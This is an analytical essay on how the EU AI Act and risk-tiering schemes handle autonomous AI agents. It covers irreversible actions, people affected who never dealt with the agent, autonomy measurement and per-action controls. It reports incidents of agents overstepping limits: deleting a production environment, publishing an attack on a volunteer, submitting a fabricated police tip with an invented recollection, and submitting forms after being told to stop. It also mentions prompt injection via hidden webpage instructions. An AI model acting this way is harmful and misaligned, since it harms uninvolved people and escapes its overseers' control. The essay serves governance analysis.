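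An assessor who rates each step separately will underestimate severity, because no single step looks dangerous. Having many steps also weakens the human check that counts towards dependence. An official who sees only the finished letter can't tell that the agent misread the income 15 steps earlier, and one who has to approve all 20 steps will probably start doing so without reading them.

### Actions that nobody can undo

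Advice usually does harm only when somebody follows it, which leaves some time to find the mistake, but an agent can act before anyone checks. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes how Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, setting off a 13-hour regional outage of the company's cloud service. Engineers can rebuild a deleted environment, but they can't undo the disruption to customers.

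The dependence axis in the German schemes combines human checks before a decision with redress after it, which is a problem when actions are irreversible. Good redress can reasonably make up for a missing check on a tax bill, since the office can refund the money, but not for a missing check on an action that nobody can undo. An assessor who averages checks and redress would give an agent credit for an appeals procedure that can't reverse the agent's action.

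### People who never dealt with the agent

Agents can also affect people who, unlike job applicants, did not apply for anything and have no relationship with the user or the provider. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe a case from February 2026 in which a volunteer on a software project turned down a contribution from an agent running on OpenClaw, a system for autonomous agents. The agent then wrote and published an article attacking the volunteer.

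That volunteer could find the article and respond to it, but someone may never learn that an agent reported her to an authority or left her out of a search. This affects almost every part of the dependence axis, because she couldn't have avoided the agent, nobody checked its output on her behalf, and she can't challenge an action she doesn't know about. Severity is also harder to estimate, because the assessor can't know in advance how many people the agent will affect.

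### What EU law provides for agents

The AI Act has no separate tier for agents. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on the European Commission's help desk for the Act, explains that the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are broad enough to cover agents. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system, so both sets of rules can apply.

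For agents, the Commission singles out the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Providers may have to build in safeguards against banned practices that an agent is reasonably likely to commit. Agents that talk to people or generate content also have to meet the transparency rules, and those with a listed use will have to meet the high-risk rules. A model's autonomy and tool use can determine whether the Commission designates it as a systemic risk.

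The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage". The AI Office is monitoring developments and has invited bids for technical work that includes testing agents' safety and security. This caution is understandable because the technology changes every few months, but it leaves providers to work out most of the details themselves.

The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 contain the most specific rule so far. Under this rule, the Commission would classify several agents as one system if they coordinate through linked actions and together serve "an intended high-risk purpose". The rule would also stop a supplier from splitting a scoring tool into harmless-looking modules. Few of an agent's steps could count as separable and stay exempt, because each step usually provides input for the next.

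The rule works well when somebody assembles agents for a listed use. It is less useful when a harmful chain has no such purpose, as with the agent that attacked the volunteer. It also doesn't settle who is responsible when the agents belong to different companies. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a policy brief from Mila, the Quebec AI institute, focuses on interactions between different companies' agents because they raise different problems from interactions between agents under one provider's control. If an employer's agent negotiates with a recruitment agency's agent, an applicant may be dropped without either provider having seen the whole chain.

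### Do the existing rules suffice?

*Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act* (Staes-Polet, 2025), from The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, analyses how the Act applies to agents. It finds that the Act's duties cover both the underlying models and the agent systems, and it matches possible safeguards to particular articles. Responsibilities extend to providers and deployers along the whole supply chain, so lawmakers have existing rules to build on.

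*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists other laws that agent providers must follow alongside the AI Act, including the GDPR, the Digital Services Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. Someone harmed by an agent may therefore have a remedy under one of these laws where the AI Act provides none. This helps people who know which company's agent harmed them much more than people who don't know an agent was involved.

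Gardhouse and Oueslati, who also work at The Future Society, agree that the Act applies in principle but argue that it falls short in practice. They examine five areas:

- Performance: the Act requires accuracy, but a task such as allocating housing assistance has to balance speed, fairness and fraud prevention, so there may be no single correct result to measure against.
- Misuse: providers of agents have only general cybersecurity duties, and the attacks the Act names don't include hidden instructions on a webpage that make a visiting agent steal its user's password.
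- Privacy: the Act's data rules assume a finite set of data that a provider can check before launch, while agents keep collecting data as they work.
- Equity: the fundamental rights impact assessment leaves out many high-risk uses, such as private employment, and deployers carry it out periodically instead of monitoring continuously.
- Oversight: the Act treats stopping a system as straightforward, but an agent that has already placed an order may have no "safe state" to return to.

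The oversight point is the strongest, because even a better stop button couldn't bring back a sent email. The accuracy point goes too far. A provider can measure whether the agent copied an applicant's income correctly, even though there may be no single right way to allocate housing assistance.

In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg want oversight to shift to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents. They argue that interactions between agents create new risks of misalignment, or behaviour that people did not intend. Oversight at this layer would put the checks where somebody can see the whole chain. It works less well when two companies' agents interact and neither company controls the layer between them.

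The two sides differ less than they seem to. Both accept that the Act covers agents, and Gardhouse and Oueslati mainly ask for technical standards and guidance that address agents explicitly, which doesn't require a new law. Better standards could make agents more accurate and easier to stop, but they wouldn't give a person outside the transaction a right to have an agent's action reviewed, because the Act gives nobody that right.

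### How closely people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through the company's public interface. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as editing a file or sending a message. To protect customers' privacy, the researchers had Claude classify each call from its context, including the agent's instructions and the conversation so far, instead of reading the calls themselves.

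| What Claude found | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval | 80% |
| A human involved in some way | 73% |
| An action that appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer | 0.8% |

The figure for human involvement is an upper limit because checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement when there was none, though it was nearly always right when it reported none. However, a customer's staff may have reviewed some actions later, and Anthropic couldn't see those reviews. Some of the riskiest actions were probably security tests that harmed nobody.

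Only 0.8% of actions were irreversible, but the share of tasks that include one could be much higher. If irreversible actions occurred at random, an agent that made 200 tool calls would have about an 80% chance of taking at least one. They are probably concentrated in certain uses, though. Software engineering made up nearly half the sample, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file, whereas an agent that writes to job applicants can't take back what it has sent.

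The researchers also studied Claude Code, the company's programming agent, where they could follow whole sessions. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

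Anthropic concludes that experienced users monitor agents instead of approving each action, and that laws shouldn't require a human to approve every action. The company sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but it is probably right about programming. A user who sees an agent break a file can stop it and restore the file, but a user who sees it send a rejection is too late to prevent it.

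The figures on human involvement also count only people on the user's side. A recruiter who approves every step counts as a human in the loop even if rejected applicants have no one to contact. In customers' software, human involvement fell from 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones, so people outside the company may have the least protection on complex tasks, where the agent does more of the work.

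### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. The model filled in and submitted the form for a real case.

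Anthropic says its Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on a web page, but the page contained no description of a perpetrator (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Anthropic's instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but did not forbid submitting forms.

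Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, and stopped the test that day. It told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Officers then found the tip in their records. Its notification email was still in the spam folder, and no detective had seen it. The police called the delay "unacceptable", while Anthropic said it had told them as soon as it finished its technical review.

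Anthropic judged in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". That fairly describes the outcome, but here the impact was minimal largely because of a spam filter in Philadelphia. Severity has to reflect the plausible worst case, which here includes detectives questioning an innocent person or wasting days on an invented witness.

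The tip probably wouldn't have fallen under any tier of the AI Act, even if the website had belonged to a European police force. The banned practices don't include false reports. The high-risk list covers certain systems that the police use, such as software that evaluates evidence, but not a test agent that happens to reach a police website. The transparency rules started to apply two weeks after the tip and mostly concern telling people that they are dealing with AI. The rules for AI models address dangers on a much larger scale.

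The German matrix might have done better. An assessor would have had to consider that almost anything could go wrong on a random webpage with a form. No human checked a submission before it went out, and the people affected couldn't avoid the agent. Under the worst-case rule, both ratings would have been high. But the assessor would first have had to think of rating a routine test that nobody had designed to make decisions about people.

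The police could contest the tip once they knew about it. A man whom detectives questioned because of it would have been in a much weaker position. He could have denied being on the street, but neither he nor the detectives would have known that the witness didn't exist. The right to challenge automated decisions wouldn't have helped him, because human officers would have decided to question him. He could have complained to an AI regulator only if he had suspected that AI was involved. He would have had some protection, because police treat anonymous tips with caution and this one had no name or contact details.

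Similar incidents have occurred. Novaknown cites reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, 19 of them in August. The department processed none of them. In a related test, the company told Claude to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times Claude submitted the form because it wrongly predicted that another confirmation page would follow. A written instruction is therefore a weak barrier. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

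### When the CV tool becomes an agent

Suppose the employer replaces its CV tool with an agent and tells it on Monday to find five people to interview. The agent searches 5,000 public profiles and invites 50 people to apply. It ranks the 400 applications that arrive, books interviews with the top five and emails rejections to the other 395. The recruiters first look at the results on Friday.

The AI Act puts the agent in the same tier as the old tool. The agent is high-risk because its purpose is recruitment, and it can't use the exemption because it profiles applicants. If the employer built it from separate agents for searching, ranking and rejecting, the Commission would classify them together. An agent that only books interview rooms could probably stay outside the high-risk tier. An agent that only sends the emails is harder to classify, because it doesn't influence the ranking but does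 turn a low rank into a rejection.

The provider must design a high-risk system so that humans can oversee it, which should at least give the recruiters a way to stop the agent. But the tier stays the same when a tool that used to give recruiters a list starts turning people down.

The German matrix does reflect this change. In the earlier example, the CV tool had invented scores of 0.5 for both harm and dependence. Harm can stay at 0.5 because losing a job is as harmful as before. Dependence should rise to perhaps 0.9, because no human reads anything before the rejections go out and the applicants can't judge the result.

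| Version | Harm | Dependence | Class by sum | Class by product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV tool | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| CV agent | 0.5 | 0.9 | 3 | 2 |

With five equal bands, the agent moves up one class whichever formula the assessor uses, but the duties in the higher class still don't suit it well. Class 3 would let auditors inspect the training data and trace individual decisions, which could uncover bias but wouldn't delay any of the agent's emails.

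With a small change to the procedure, the employer could let people correct rejections that are now practically irreversible. The agent could write the rejections on Friday and tell applicants that they will become final a week later. During that week, the employer would keep the post open, recruiters could read a sample of the low-ranked CVs, and applicants could ask for a person to read theirs.

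The agent may also give more applicants a legal right to object. When recruiters read the top 40 CVs themselves, Article 22 of the GDPR very probably protected only the other 360 applicants, whereas it now very probably protects all 395 whom the agent rejected.

The 4,950 people whom the agent found but didn't invite have the least power to contest the decision. Each of them lost little, because nobody has a right to an invitation. But if the search systematically passed over women with career gaps, those women would be missing from the 400 applications, and even a perfect appeals procedure for applicants wouldn't help them.

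### Tiers based on autonomy

An alternative is to sort agents by how independently they work, and Anthropic's study summarises several proposals for doing so. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from an operator, who directs the work, to an observer, who mostly watches. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) describe agents on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Regulators could match the resulting profiles to particular problems. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, because risk rises with autonomy.

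Autonomy levels would distinguish a CV tool from a CV agent, which the AI Act's tiers do not. They are easy to explain, and an employer can lower a system's level by having recruiters do more of the work.

Autonomy, though, is an unreliable measure of danger. Anthropic's researchers had Claude rate groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for both risk and autonomy.

| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
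|---|---|---|
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

The scores are rough, and the researchers use them only for comparison. But a scheme based on autonomy alone would wrongly supervise meeting reminders more strictly than medical records. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profile partly avoids this problem because it includes other dimensions, but someone must decide how to combine them to produce a single tier.

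Autonomy can also vary within a single product. It depends on the model, the design and how the user chooses to supervise the agent, as the Claude Code figures illustrate. If a user switches on automatic approval, her agent moves to a different level of autonomy without any change in its code, and the provider can't have certified it for both levels.

The more basic problem for contestability is that Feng and colleagues' levels describe the user's role. An agent is at a lower level if a recruiter approves each rejection than if the recruiter only watches. But the lower level doesn't help a rejected applicant contest the decision if the recruiter approves all 395 rejections in one click and nobody answers her email.

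### Tiers based on single actions

Another approach is to set the controls by what an agent may do. Software companies already work this way. Cursor, which makes a programming tool with agents, covers many commands with lists of allowed actions or by confining the agent to a closed environment. A classifier, which is itself software, allows or blocks most of the rest one at a time. For the CV agent, a scheme might look like this:

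| Action | Can someone undo it? | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Change an applicant's rank | Yes, until recruiters act on it | Automatic, with a record |
| Invite someone to an interview | Partly, though withdrawing it would be unkind | Automatic up to a fixed number |
| Reject an applicant | Hardly, once somebody else has the job | Human approval or a week's delay |
| Delete an application | Only if there is a backup | Blocked |

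This fits the problem of irreversible actions better than tiers for whole systems do. It also partly answers Anthropic's objection to approving every action. If 0.8% of actions are irreversible, a human would have to approve about eight in every 1,000. The share would be much higher for some agents. If the CV agent made 2,000 tool calls and 395 of them sent rejections, recruiters would have to approve almost a fifth of its actions, which is reasonable when each rejection ends somebody's chance of a job.

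A rule like this could have stopped the false tip if the software had enforced it. Anthropic's instructions already included a short list of forbidden actions, but "destructive" was too vague to cover a false witness statement. Cursor describes a similar problem with its classifier, which allowed the same action in some runs and blocked it in others, usually because the policy or prompt was underspecified. "Never submit a form to a public authority" would be much clearer, but it would also stop an agent from filing a user's tax return.

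Controls on single actions can miss harm that builds up. Suppose a shop lets its agent refund up to €50 without approval. The agent could refund €49 to each of 200 fraudsters and lose €9,800 without breaking the rule, so the shop would also need a limit on the total. Permissions can also be harmful in combination. An agent allowed both to read patients' records and to send emails can leak the records. Nobody could tell from a list of permissions that the CV agent ranks women too low, so the high-risk duties for recruitment would still be necessary.

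Records of an agent's actions would help people contest them. AAIF, a group that publishes guidance on building agents, gives the example of an agent that issues a refund in a few seconds. The company may later have to show which policy allowed the payment and who could have stopped it. A customer who didn't get a refund could use the same kind of record, if the company has to show it to her.

People outside the transaction would also need to know that an agent had acted. Chan and colleagues (2024) assessed how agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs could make agents more visible. If the tip in Philadelphia had carried an identifier and a contact address, any officer who opened it could have seen that an agent wrote it and contacted Anthropic. That alone wouldn't have shortened the delay, because the notification email stayed in the spam folder. The identifier would also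 have reached only the police, so a man questioned because of the tip would have had to rely on them to tell him an agent wrote it.
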